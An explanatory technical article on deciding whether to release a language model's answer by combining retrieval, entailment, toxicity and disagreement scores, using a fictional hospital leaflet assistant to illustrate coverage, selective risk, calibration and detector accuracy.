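# Deciding whether to release a language model's output: combining retrieval, entailment, toxicity and disagreement checks

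## What is a release signal, and what is it made of?

A language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to text. Companies, hospitals and public bodies now give these programs to people who act on the output, some of which is false, offensive or dangerous. An operator can therefore add software that tests every output before the user sees it.

A *check* is an automatic test that returns a score. The system rescales each score to run from 0 to 1, with higher meaning worse, to get a *risk score*. It then computes one number from several risk scores, the *combined score*, and compares it with a fixed value, the *release threshold*. If the combined score is above the threshold, the system holds the output, meaning it refuses to answer, rewrites the text or sends it to a person. Otherwise, the user sees the output unchanged. A combined score used this way is a *release signal*.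 It is used to decide whether to release individual outputs; whether a company should ship a new model is a separate question.

Instructing a model to be careful may help, but it still leaves many errors for a later check to catch. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested six models on 171 patient questions, with instructions not to assume anything about the patient's condition that nobody had established. The models' average error rates ranged from 36.3% to 59.1%, and even the best pairing of a model with background information erred on 28.1% of the questions.

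### One answer, four checks

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that answers patients' questions from the hospital's leaflets. The hospital and its numbers are fictional, but the setting is realistic. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) describes an assistant that stores instructions for common lab tests, splits them into overlapping pieces of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and fetches the five pieces closest to the patient's question. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* followed patients with rheumatic diseases as they used such systems in daily life. They often asked about practical matters, such as what to expect from a medication. They also asked questions in the evenings and at weekends, when a hospital would struggle to have a nurse read each reply before the patient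 saw it.

A patient writes that she has a colonoscopy on Thursday and asks whether to stop her blood thinner. The assistant fetches the colonoscopy leaflet and generates an answer: stop the tablets two days before. The leaflet gives no such rule. It tells patients on blood thinners to ring the endoscopy unit for individual instructions. So this is a *bad output*, one that the hospital should not release because it is wrong, unsupported or harmful. Four checks now run on it:

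- Retrieval support measures how closely the fetched leaflet passages match the answer. They match well here, with a similarity of 0.89.
- Entailment measures whether the passages, if true, make the answer's claims true. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, returns a probability of 0.40.
- Toxicity measures how likely a reader is to find the text insulting, hateful or threatening. The score is 0.01.
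- Disagreement measures how often several models, or several runs of one model, give different answers to the same question. The system generates five more answers, and one of the five tells the patient to keep taking the tablets, which gives 0.20.

A high similarity supports releasing the output, while a high toxicity score counts against it. Before combining the scores, the system subtracts the similarity and the entailment probability from 1, so that a higher score always means more risk. The four risk scores are then 0.11, 0.60, 0.01 and 0.20. A plain average, one of the simplest ways to combine them, gives 0.23.

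With a release threshold of 0.20, the system holds the answer and asks the patient to ring the unit, but with a threshold of 0.33 it shows her the wrong advice. The entailment check caught the problem and gave the answer a score of 0.60, but averaging that with three low scores made the combined score too low to hold the answer at the higher threshold.

An operator can also keep the results of the checks separate. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) does this in a pipeline that builds a test set from patient records. A language model reviews each answer and returns separate flags for invented values, contradictions, dangerous recommendations and incompleteness. If the reviewing model marks the answer as invalid, the pipeline discards it and generates another, up to three times. Merging the flags into one number would give the operator a single threshold to adjust, but would lose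 the reason for a failure.

### Coverage and selective risk

An example shows what the dial does. A nurse has read ten outputs from the hospital's assistant and marked each as good or bad.

| Output | Patient's question | Combined score | Nurse's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Where do I park for day surgery? | 0.02 | good |
| B | When can my family visit? | 0.06 | good |
| C | What do I bring for one night? | 0.11 | good |
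| D | Do I fast before a cholesterol test? | 0.14 | good |
| E | How often do I change the dressing? | 0.17 | good |
| F | Do I stop my blood thinner before a colonoscopy? | 0.23 | bad |
| G | When can I drive again? | 0.26 | good |
| H | Can I take these two painkillers together? | 0.31 | bad |
| I | Can a fever after chemotherapy wait until Monday? | 0.34 | bad |
| J | Do I double the dose after a missed tablet? | 0.36 | bad |

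*Coverage* is the share of all outputs that the system releases. *Selective risk* is the share of released outputs that are bad. With the threshold at 0.20, the system releases A to E, so coverage is 5/10, or 50%, and selective risk is zero. With the threshold at 0.33, it releases A to H. Coverage rises to 80%, but two of the eight released outputs, F and H, are bad, so selective risk rises to 2/8, or 25%.

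Selective risk is the error rate among the questions a system answers, but it is easy to divide by all the questions asked instead. In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) gave 62 cancer questions to six chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2024. Plain GPT-4 answered every question, and about 40% of its answers contained hallucinations, which the study defined as false or unsubstantiated content with a risk of medical harm. GPT-4 restricted to the National Cancer Center of Japan's information site answered only 22 questions, with no hallucinations. A third version, which drew on Google results, had hallucination rates of 6% on questions the Center's site covered and 19% on the rest, but those are shares of the questions asked. It answered only 30 of the 62, and eight of those answers contained hallucinations,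 so its selective risk, the figure that matters to someone reading an answer, was 27%.

These chatbots had no separate gate. The models themselves produced the refusals, under instructions to indicate when they had no answer. The same trade-off still applies. Of the 40 questions that the restricted GPT-4 left unanswered, 31 concerned matters that the Center's site did not cover, so not answering was correct. Patients could have had answers to only the other nine.

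Holding an output also takes somebody's time. *CG-Probes* (2026) studies automatic filters that pick out medically urgent queries in a Czech cancer hospital's search logs. It names missed urgent queries as the main risk, followed by the burden on clinicians who must review false alarms. Once the leaflet assistant's held outputs go to a nurse, false alarms take up the nurse's time too.

### Good ranking, bad probabilities

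Coverage and selective risk describe the score at one threshold. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes it across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad output gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table has four bad outputs and six good ones, which makes 24 pairs. The bad output has the higher score in every pair except F and G, so the AUROC is 23/24, or about 0.96.

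Now read the same scores as probabilities. *Calibration* is the match between stated probability and observed frequency: of all outputs scored 0.2, 20% should be bad. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the outputs into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual share of bad outputs, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of outputs. With two bins:

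- A to E have an average score of 0.10, and none is bad. The gap is 0.10.
- F to J have an average score of 0.30, and four of the five are bad. The gap is 0.50.

The ECE is (0.10 + 0.50)/2 = 0.30, which is very high. This is a toy calculation with two bins and ten outputs, and the ECE also changes with the number of bins. A manager who mistakes the score for a probability might set the threshold at 0.5 to hold any output that is more likely bad than good. All ten outputs would then be released, including four bad ones.

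The problem is the size of the scores, not their order. If A to E instead scored from 0.01 to 0.05 and F to J from 0.70 to 0.90, in the same order as before, the AUROC would still be 0.96 and the ECE would fall to about 0.02. The manager's threshold of 0.5 would then hold back all four bad outputs and one good one, G.

This happens with real scores. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained a small classifier on the internal state of a language model to predict whether its answers were correct. (Their scores run the other way, so higher is better.) The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.88 with an ECE of 0.22. A standard order-preserving rescaling cut the ECE to 0.006 and left the AUROC unchanged.

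They also found the reverse case. When they prompted the model to rate its own answers, the ratings had a low ECE (0.07) but an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than chance. The ratings looked calibrated because they clustered near the model's overall accuracy. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that even a constant score can be perfectly calibrated. For the outputs in the table, a constant score of 0.40 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which ones to hold.

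The difference affects coverage. With a target of 95% accuracy among released answers, 62% of the workload could be released using the trained classifier. Nothing could be released using the self-ratings, because they did not reach even a 90% target at any threshold. These exact figures may not hold elsewhere, since Alves and Vermeersch used a single small model and took about 98% of the questions from one dataset. But in general, rescaling scores can fix bad calibration, but it can't fix bad ranking if it keeps the scores in the same order.

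### The reject option

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, and assigned weights to errors, to rejections and to correct readings in order to find the best rule for when a machine should decline to read. Pattern recognition has since known this as the reject option. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave it the name selective classification and analysed the trade-off between risk and coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, then brought it to deep networks. They paired a classifier with a function that accepts a prediction only if its confidence score reaches a threshold, and they asked of that score only that it rank predictions. On ImageNet, a standard image collection, their method guaranteed an error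 of 2% with 99.9% probability while covering almost 60% of the test images. (An image counted as correct if the right label was among the top five guesses.)

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two grounds for rejection, and both apply in the hospital. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs of a familiar kind where the model cannot determine the right answer, for example because the question doesn't say which operation the patient had. Novelty rejection is for inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a patient's question about a treatment introduced last month.

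The notion of an error is harder to carry over from classification to generated text. A classifier picks a label from a fixed list, and that label is either right or wrong, but a paragraph of advice can be right in three sentences and wrong in the fourth, or right throughout and cruel. Selective risk has no meaning until someone defines a "bad" output, and studies define it differently.

### Where a single check fails

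El-Yaniv and Wiener also analysed a rule that resembles the disagreement check. Their system answers only when every candidate classifier that fits the training data gives the same label. They prove that it never errs if the true classifier is one of the candidates, because a unanimous label must then match the true classifier's label.

That assumption does not hold for language models. Lin and colleagues note that models may share training histories, so their agreement can reflect a common error. All five extra answers in the colonoscopy case could have been "two days", which would have given a reassuring disagreement score of 0.

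The other checks miss equally simple problems. The entailment check passes an answer that states the leaflet's advice on smoking correctly but calls the patient an idiot. The toxicity check catches the insult but passes a polite, false answer, which the entailment check catches. The entailment check also passes an answer that follows from a leaflet that went out of date last year. Retrieval can supply the right leaflet even when the answer makes a claim that the leaflet does not contain, as happened with the blood thinner answer.

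Pearson, Reyburn and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus GPT-4o for Patient-Facing Gynecological Cancer Information*, list several such failures as risks for patient information: confident false claims, outdated guidance and references that do not support the statement beside them. They also list the omission of warning symptoms, which all four checks can miss. An answer that leaves out "go to hospital if you have a fever" can still match the leaflet, follow from it, contain no toxic language and agree with every other run.

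So four checks are better than one only to the extent that they catch different failures, and some failures escape all four. Other evidence may help with those. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) gives a checking model up to five similar patient messages and the replies that clinicians wrote to them. If clinicians usually include the warning about fever, it will at least be in the material the checking model bases its verdict on.

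### Doubt and harm

People use the word "uncertainty" for two quantities that we need to separate when deciding whether to release an answer. The first is doubt about correctness, or how likely the answer is to be wrong. The second is the risk of harm, or how much damage we can expect if the patient reads it. The risk of harm depends on both doubt and the stakes. A 2% chance of a wrong dose after a missed tablet may be far worse than a 30% chance of wrong parking directions, which would delay someone by ten minutes. An insult does harm even when every fact in the answer is certain.

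*A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces*, which examined chatbot answers about shingles, concludes that better factual accuracy alone may not make such answers safe for patients. Nishisako and colleagues accounted for harm in their labels. They labelled a hedged statement that sugar may promote cancer growth a hallucination, because a patient could be harmed by acting on it, but labelled a hedged statement that supervised exercise can help "unclear". With labels like these, selective risk measures how often released answers are dangerous. Labels from a trivia dataset only mark whether answers are wrong, so a threshold tuned on them may not withhold the dangerous ones.

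The right response to doubt depends on its cause. If the patient's question is ambiguous, the system should ask her what she means, but if the model lacks a fact, the system should look it up or pass the question to a person. Lin and colleagues argue that a single number merging these two kinds of doubt is not enough to identify the right response. The hospital's combined score of 0.23 for the blood thinner answer merges even more, averaging a similarity, a probability that a claim follows from a text, a rating of offensiveness and a count of dissenting answers. The result is neither the chance that the answer is wrong nor the harm to expect from releasing it.

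## What do retrieval and entailment checks say about an answer?

The assistant's answer about the blood thinner had a similarity of 0.89 to the leaflet but an entailment probability of only 0.40. The similarity is high because "Stop the tablets two days before" refers to the same drug and procedure as the leaflet and uses many of the same words.

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe an error at their own company. A language model drafted a message that credited an attorney with an appellate decision, and nobody checked it before it was sent. The attorney had written about the decision but never litigated the case. A similarity score would probably have been high because he was connected to the case, even though the message misstated how.

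### Retrieval scores

"Retrieval score" can refer to several quantities, and a threshold chosen for one can't be applied to another. The one that takes the least compute is the similarity between the question and a passage. The retriever converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Because the system computes this score before it generates an answer, right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score.

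A retrieval score measures whether a passage is on the question's topic. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025) illustrate this in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* with a question about who sings a duet with Reba McEntire. The retriever's top two passages were both about the song. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, answered correctly from the one that named Linda Davis. It answered "Patti LaBelle" from the other, which described the song's video and mentioned an album by LaBelle.

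An operator can instead count the claims in the answer and compute the share that at least one retrieved passage supports. This score does depend on the answer, but it gives every claim the same weight. An answer with three supported claims out of four scores 0.75, whether the unsupported claim is about parking or a drug dose.

Another option is to test whether the system fetches the same evidence when it tries again. Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know*, did this with a model that summarises biomedical data by querying a database. They ran each task five times and recorded which tables each run used. If a share p of the runs used a given table, the instability of that table is the binary entropy

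H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 0 when every run uses the table and 1 when half of them do. Their retrieval uncertainty is the average of H over all tables that any run used. Suppose the hospital's assistant searches five times and fetches the colonoscopy leaflet every time, the blood thinner leaflet three times and a diet leaflet once. The three entropies are 0, 0.97 and 0.72, and the retrieval uncertainty is 0.56.

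The score is only meaningful if the search can vary between runs. A model that writes its own database queries will write different ones each time, but a retriever that compares fixed embeddings always returns the same passages and scores 0. A system that retrieves last year's leaflet in all five runs also scores 0, even though the leaflet may be out of date. The score may also rise because the system alternates between two leaflets with identical advice.

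Stoisser and colleagues measured how well two scores sorted summaries by their share of correct claims, on a scale where 0 is random order and 1 is perfect order. Retrieval uncertainty got 0.24 to 0.38, and a score based on the summaries themselves did better, at 0.37 to 0.47. These figures are rough because there were only 20 test tasks per database, and they may not carry over from tables to text passages.

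Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata's own score predicts whether a passage will help a particular model. To make training data, they gave the model one passage at a time and recorded whether its answer was correct (a = 1 if so, 0 if not) and the probability e that the passage entails the answer. The *utility* of the passage is (a + e)/2. A correct answer with strong support gives a utility near 1, a wrong answer without support gives one near 0, and a wrong answer that the passage fully supports gives 0.5. A small network learns to predict utility from the question and the passage. At run time, the system scores each of the five retrieved passages and keeps the highest score.

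Across six question sets and four models, this score detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80. Prompting each model to judge whether its own answer was true gave an average of 0.70 to 0.78 and required a far longer prompt. The gap was widest on questions about things that do not exist. For these questions, the retriever can find only close but inexact matches, and the researchers suspect that the models answer confidently and then fail to detect the error.

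Training the predictor on what the model actually did with a passage seems to matter. In the February 2025 version of the paper, the researchers trained the ranking part of the predictor on entailment alone, and AUROC fell by 0.08 for each of three models. However, each model and each type of question needs its own training set of thousands of questions, and performance drops on other types. Keeping the highest score also assumes that one passage is enough. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that often need facts from two passages, the models' judgements of their own answers beat predicted utility for three of the four models.

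These checks don't establish whether the passages contain an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of passages as sufficient for a question if some plausible answer exists given the information in them. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

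Sufficiency differs from entailment, which is judged against a particular answer. If the passages entail an answer, they are sufficient, but they can be sufficient without entailing the answer the model gave. On 115 deliberately hard, human-labelled examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly 93% of the time. An entailment model was correct 82.6% of the time, even though it was given the reference answer.

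Sufficiency would make a poor release rule by itself. The colonoscopy leaflet was sufficient for the patient's question, since it told her to ring the unit, but the assistant still invented a rule. Joren and colleagues also found that leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient, mostly, they believe, because the models had learned the answers in training. Holding all those outputs would have withheld many correct answers. But releasing them all is risky too, because retrieval made the models more likely to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without passages but only 18.6% with them.

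### Checking an answer claim by claim

In the usual entailment check, a language model first splits the answer into separate claims. An NLI model then scores each claim against each passage, giving the probability s_ij that passage j entails claim i. Each claim takes the score of its highest-scoring passage, s_i = max_j s_ij. The system then reduces the claim scores to one number, usually their mean or minimum.

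Suppose the colonoscopy patient had asked a broader question, how to prepare for Thursday, and the assistant's answer made four claims. The system has fetched three passages from the leaflet.

| Claim in the answer | Passage on diet and laxatives | Passage on medicines | Passage on going home | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink only clear fluids on Wednesday | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Take the laxative at six on Wednesday evening | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
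| Stop your blood thinner two days before | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Have someone take you home | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The mean of the last column is 0.82, which gives a risk score of 0.18. If entailment were the only check, this answer would pass at both release thresholds used so far, 0.20 and 0.33. Using the minimum instead, 0.40, gives a risk score of 0.60, and the answer would be held at both thresholds. The dangerous sentence is the same one as before, but the three correct claims around it have raised the mean. More correct claims would raise it further. With nineteen claims at 0.96 and one at 0.40, the mean is 0.93.

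The minimum has the opposite weakness, because one mistaken low score is enough to hold a good answer, and a long answer gives the detector more chances to make a mistake. Hobbs and Hinson found that two commercial detectors each accepted about 89% of supported claims. If the mistakes were independent, an answer with four supported claims would pass 63% of the time (0.89⁴), and one with ten would pass 31%. An operator who uses the minimum therefore needs either a very accurate detector or short answers. For medical advice, the minimum still seems the better starting point, because a good average score doesn't help a patient who follows the one wrong instruction.

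Keeping only the best-scoring passage for each claim also causes two kinds of error. First, if one leaflet supports a claim and a newer one contradicts it, the maximum score reflects only the support. Second, a claim may follow only from several passages combined. If one passage states that colonoscopy patients receive a sedative and another states that nobody may drive after a sedative, neither alone entails "do not drive after your colonoscopy", though the two together do. Scoring the claim against all the passages joined together would fix the second error, as long as the detector can handle the longer text and the extra step of reasoning.

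Some evidence suggests that splitting an answer before checking it helps. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) altered correct answers to different degrees and tested how closely various scores tracked the amount of alteration. A pipeline that split the text with one model and classified the sentences with an NLI model had a rank correlation of −0.96 with the amount of alteration, where −1 would be perfect. Language models that judged the answer directly had correlations of −0.79 and −0.81. The models in the two set-ups differed in size, so splitting may not explain the whole difference.

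### How accurate the detectors are

A model can add unsupported content even when it is given the right document. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard, run by the company Vectara, that measures how often models do this when summarising a document. In October 2026 the rates for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%.

The standard test for detectors of unsupported claims is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have marked claims as supported or unsupported by a document. Detectors are scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch. Guessing gives 50%. The best system on the public leaderboard in November 2026 scored 79.45%. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51% for GauntletScore, their combination of three models, and rightly call the two systems indistinguishable,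 since GauntletScore's 95% interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%. MiniCheck-7B, a small specialised detector from 2024, scores 77.4% according to *HalluGuard* (2025). *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 78.1% for a detector about a seventh of MiniCheck-7B's size.

So two years of work have added about two points. The differences between datasets are much larger:

| Dataset | MiniCheck-7B | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|
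| ExpertQA (specialists' questions) | 59.2% | 60.0% |
| AggreFact-CNN (summaries of news articles) | 65.5% | 76.5% |
| RAGTruth (answers based on retrieved text) | 84.0% | 87.8% |
| REVEAL (steps of reasoning) | 88.0% | 90.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 77.4% | 79.5% |

Part of the trouble lies in the labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, drew 1,749 examples from these 11 datasets and three others. They reviewed the ones where language models had given a well-argued verdict against the human label, and found that 6.7% of all the examples had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. After they had corrected or removed these, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine models. The number of claims labelled unsupported fell from 50 to 29 in their ExpertQA sample and from 47 to 21 in their AggreFact-CNN sample. Those are the two datasets on which MiniCheck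 scores worst, so its true accuracy there may be better than the table suggests. (The review could only find errors that a model had disputed, which favours the models somewhat.)

Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a detector makes. The two commercial detectors that accepted 89% of supported claims caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, such a detector flags 67 of them along with 99 supported claims, so about 60% of its alarms are false. Of the 834 claims it passes, 33 are unsupported, or about 4%, compared with 10% before the check.

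An operator can do better by trusting only the confident verdicts. When both detectors found a claim supported with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time, but only 20% of the claims met that condition. For this use, how well a detector ranks claims matters more than its accuracy at one cut-off. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports a median AUROC, a measure of ranking, of 0.82 over six hallucination benchmarks for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text.

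Accuracy also depends on the subject. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), a smaller version of MiniCheck correctly judged 83% of about 3,000 claims from biographies, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, *ThinknCheck* reports a balanced accuracy of 50.0% for MiniCheck-7B, the same as guessing, and 64.7% for its own detector. On three sets of financial claims, *FISCAL* (2025) found MiniCheck-7B between 59% and 72% accurate. Further training on synthetic financial claims raised its accuracy by 15 points on test data of the same kind, but only by four to six points on the two outside benchmarks. A hospital would have to test a detector on its own leaflets, since these figures don't predict the detector's accuracy on them.

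### Support is not truth

Even a perfect detector would only establish that an answer follows from the passages, so it would still pass an answer taken from last year's leaflet. Joren and colleagues also deliberately let passages count as sufficient context when the answer in them is wrong, because a deployed system has no reference answer to compare with. Retrieval and entailment checks use the same passages, so if a leaflet is outdated, both can pass an outdated answer.

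It is also common for a claim to be true when no retrieved passage supports it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) compared 400 sentences from four models' answers with authoritative reference passages. The NLI model classed 5.8% as entailed, 32.8% as contradicted and 61.5% as neutral (neither supported nor contradicted by the passage). The paper describes many of the neutral sentences as plausible. A check that uses only the entailment probability would treat nearly all 400 sentences as suspect, and would give similar scores to a claim the passage never mentions and one it contradicts. It makes sense to keep the contradiction probability as a separate number, because a contradicted claim is a reason to hold the output, while a neutral one may only be a reason to search again.

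Splitting an answer can also cause errors, because a sentence that was clear in its paragraph may be unclear on its own. When Seo and colleagues prepared their examples, they had a language model read each statement without its document, and discarded about 42% as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't specify what "this" is. Those statements came from benchmarks, so the rate for a given splitter may be lower, but the hospital's assistant could easily produce "Do not take it on the morning of the test", and a detector might match "it" to the wrong medicine.

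Splitting can also remove a condition. A poor splitter might reduce "If you have kidney disease, do not use this laxative" to "do not use this laxative". The leaflet does not support that claim, so the system would hold a correct answer. If the answer itself omits a condition that the leaflet attaches to its advice, the detector has to detect the omission, which is harder when the passage matches everything else in the answer.

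### Uncertainty estimates after retrieval

Many systems use a different kind of score alongside these checks, or in place of them: an estimate of the model's uncertainty, taken from the probabilities it assigns to its own words or from the spread of several sampled answers (some methods use entailment to decide which samples mean the same). Researchers developed most of these estimates for models that answer without documents. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, examined whether they still work once the prompt contains retrieved passages. (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation.)

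Five axioms describe how a model's uncertainty should change when it is given retrieved passages. Each compares the model's answer without the passages to its answer with them. The axioms assume that the passages are true and do not contradict one another.

| Axiom | Answer after retrieval | What the passages do | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | Support it | Fall |
| 2 | Unchanged | Contradict it | Rise |
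| 3 | Changed | Contradict the old answer, support the new | Fall |
| 4 | Changed | Support the old answer, contradict the new | Rise |
| 5 | Unchanged | Have nothing to do with it | Stay about the same |

Soudani and colleagues tested seven uncertainty estimates on Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, with 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. They used three ordinary retrievers, and also passages that they knew to be relevant or irrelevant. The estimates generally satisfied Axioms 1 and 3, which require uncertainty to fall, and mostly failed the rest, because adding passages lowered the estimated uncertainty almost regardless of what the passages contained. One estimate, based on how much ten sampled answers differ, averaged 0.48 for Mistral on PopQA questions without any passage, 0.03 with a relevant passage, and 0.05 with an irrelevant one.

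Axiom 4 is the most worrying case for a release decision, because it covers cases in which the model changed a correct answer. With Llama2 and a relevant passage, the same estimate fell from 0.46 to 0.14 on these questions, although it should have risen. The evidence on Axiom 2 is weaker. In the main test, the researchers counted every case in which the model gave the same wrong answer twice, without checking whether the passage contradicted that answer, so some of the passages may only have been unhelpful. With passages known to be relevant, the changes on PopQA were not statistically significant.

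Axiom 5 gave mixed results. Adding an irrelevant passage slightly raised most uncertainty estimates when Llama2 kept its answer. Llama2's average uncertainty over all PopQA questions still fell, so the fall came from questions where the irrelevant passage had changed the answer. The models are old and small, and the answers were a few words long, so the exact numbers may not hold for current systems. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata saw the same pattern in somewhat newer models, whose sampled answers varied less once passages were in the prompt.

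Soudani and colleagues also propose a repair. They multiply the uncertainty estimate by 1.20 − α, where

α = 0.05 E + 0.05 R₁ + 0.90 R₂.

Here E is how much the old answer, generated without the passages, agrees with the new one, generated with them. R₁ is how much the passages support the old answer, and R₂ is how much they support the new one. All three run from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the weights by searching for values that satisfied the axioms and raised AUROC on a validation set. If the passages don't support the new answer at all, its uncertainty rises by 10% to 20%. If the passages fully support it, its uncertainty falls by at least 70%.

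When MiniCheck supplied the support scores, the AUROC of semantic entropy, a widely used uncertainty estimate based on the meanings of sampled answers, rose from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA and from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA. The researchers credit the axioms, but the share of PopQA cases that satisfied Axiom 2 stayed at 32%. Most of the gain probably comes from adding an entailment check on the final answer, since R₂ has nine-tenths of the weight. That check assumes that the passages are true, so it would also cut the uncertainty of an answer copied from last year's leaflet by at least 70%.

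## What does a toxicity score measure, and is it a kind of uncertainty?

Unlike the retrieval and entailment checks, the toxicity check needs no documents. It takes the answer as input, and often the patient's question too. Its score estimates how readers would react to the text, or whether the text breaks a policy, neither of which has much to do with whether the answer is correct.

### Where the number comes from

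A toxicity classifier learns from text that people have rated. Civil Comments, a common source, contains 1.8 million online comments, each labelled with the fraction of raters who called it toxic. If three raters in ten called a comment toxic, its label is 0.3. A model trained on these labels estimates what share of similar raters would call a new text toxic. Developers can also round the labels first, so that a comment counts as toxic if at least half its raters called it toxic. The model then estimates the chance that a majority would call the text toxic. For a comment that 60% of readers consistently call toxic, the share is 0.6 but the chance of a majority is close to 1.

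A guard model works differently. It is a language model trained to judge whether a message or a reply breaks a written safety policy, and it gives its verdict as a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, explain how to get a probability out of it. The software takes the raw scores z that the model assigns to the two words and computes

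p(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe)).

A guard's score doesn't estimate a share of raters, so a guard's 0.3 and a classifier's 0.3 mean different things. Guards can also be poor at detecting ordinary rudeness. Yadav (2026) ran five guards on 435 comments from Civil Comments in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* and got AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.83. Google's toxicity classifier, Perspective, reached 0.95, but it had the advantage of being trained on that collection.

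A guard's score for an answer also depends on the question. Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, 100 safe and 100 unsafe questions and replaced every answer with a blank space. The average probability of "safe" was 63% after a safe question and 16% after an unsafe one. A patient's question about overdoses may therefore make a good reply score as less safe.

### Probability, doubt and disagreement

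Let p be the estimated probability that an answer is toxic. Suppose the assistant generates one answer that calls the patient stupid for missing a tablet, with p = 0.95, and another that tells her rather curtly to read the leaflet next time, with p = 0.5. The insult is the more dangerous of the two, but the curt answer is the more uncertain. A common measure of this uncertainty is closeness to the decision boundary,

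u = 1 − |2p − 1|,

which is 1 when p = 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The curt answer has u = 1 and the insult has u = 0.10. A polite answer with p = 0.05 also has u = 0.10, so an operator who put u into the combined score would give the insult and the polite answer the same risk. The risk score has to be p. The system can refuse or rewrite the insult without asking anyone, whereas the curt answer may be worth a nurse's time.

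Disagreement among human raters is a third quantity. If a fraction p_h of raters call a text toxic, the binary entropy H(p_h) measures their disagreement, using the same function that measured the instability of retrieval. It is highest when the raters split evenly. A model can give a highly confident score to a text that divides people. In one of Yadav's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.96 to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of raters called toxic. Conversely, a model may return 0.5 for slang that is absent from its training data but that every local reader would recognise as friendly.

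### Which texts should a person read?

Yadav tested whether one confidence signal can find both the comments that people disagree about and the comments where an automatic decision is likely to have bad consequences. The study used 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, with extra weight on disputed ones. An unnamed commercial model answered ten yes/no questions about each comment. The main question was whether the comment was toxic, six were about specific kinds of toxicity (such as threats, insults or obscenity), and three were about sarcasm, coded language and personal targets. The study compared u, computed from the main question, with *decomposition-spread*, the average binary entropy of the answers to the six specific questions. The spread is high when several of those answers are close to 0.5.

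The spread had an AUROC of 0.75 at finding the quarter of comments on which raters disagreed most, while u had 0.46, slightly worse than chance. But u was better than the spread at reducing penalties. Yadav's main setting set the penalty at 5 for leaving a toxic comment up, 1 for removing a harmless one and 0.5 for asking a person. If we apply those penalties to the assistant's answers, the average penalty is 5p for releasing an answer and 1 − p for refusing it.

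| p | u | Cost of releasing | Cost of refusing | Saved by asking a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 4.75 | 0.05 | nothing |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | nothing |
| 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.98 | nothing |

With these losses, the curt answer isn't worth a nurse's time after all, because the expected loss from refusing it is no higher than from asking her. Her review is most useful for answers with p near 1/6, where both automatic actions have high expected losses.

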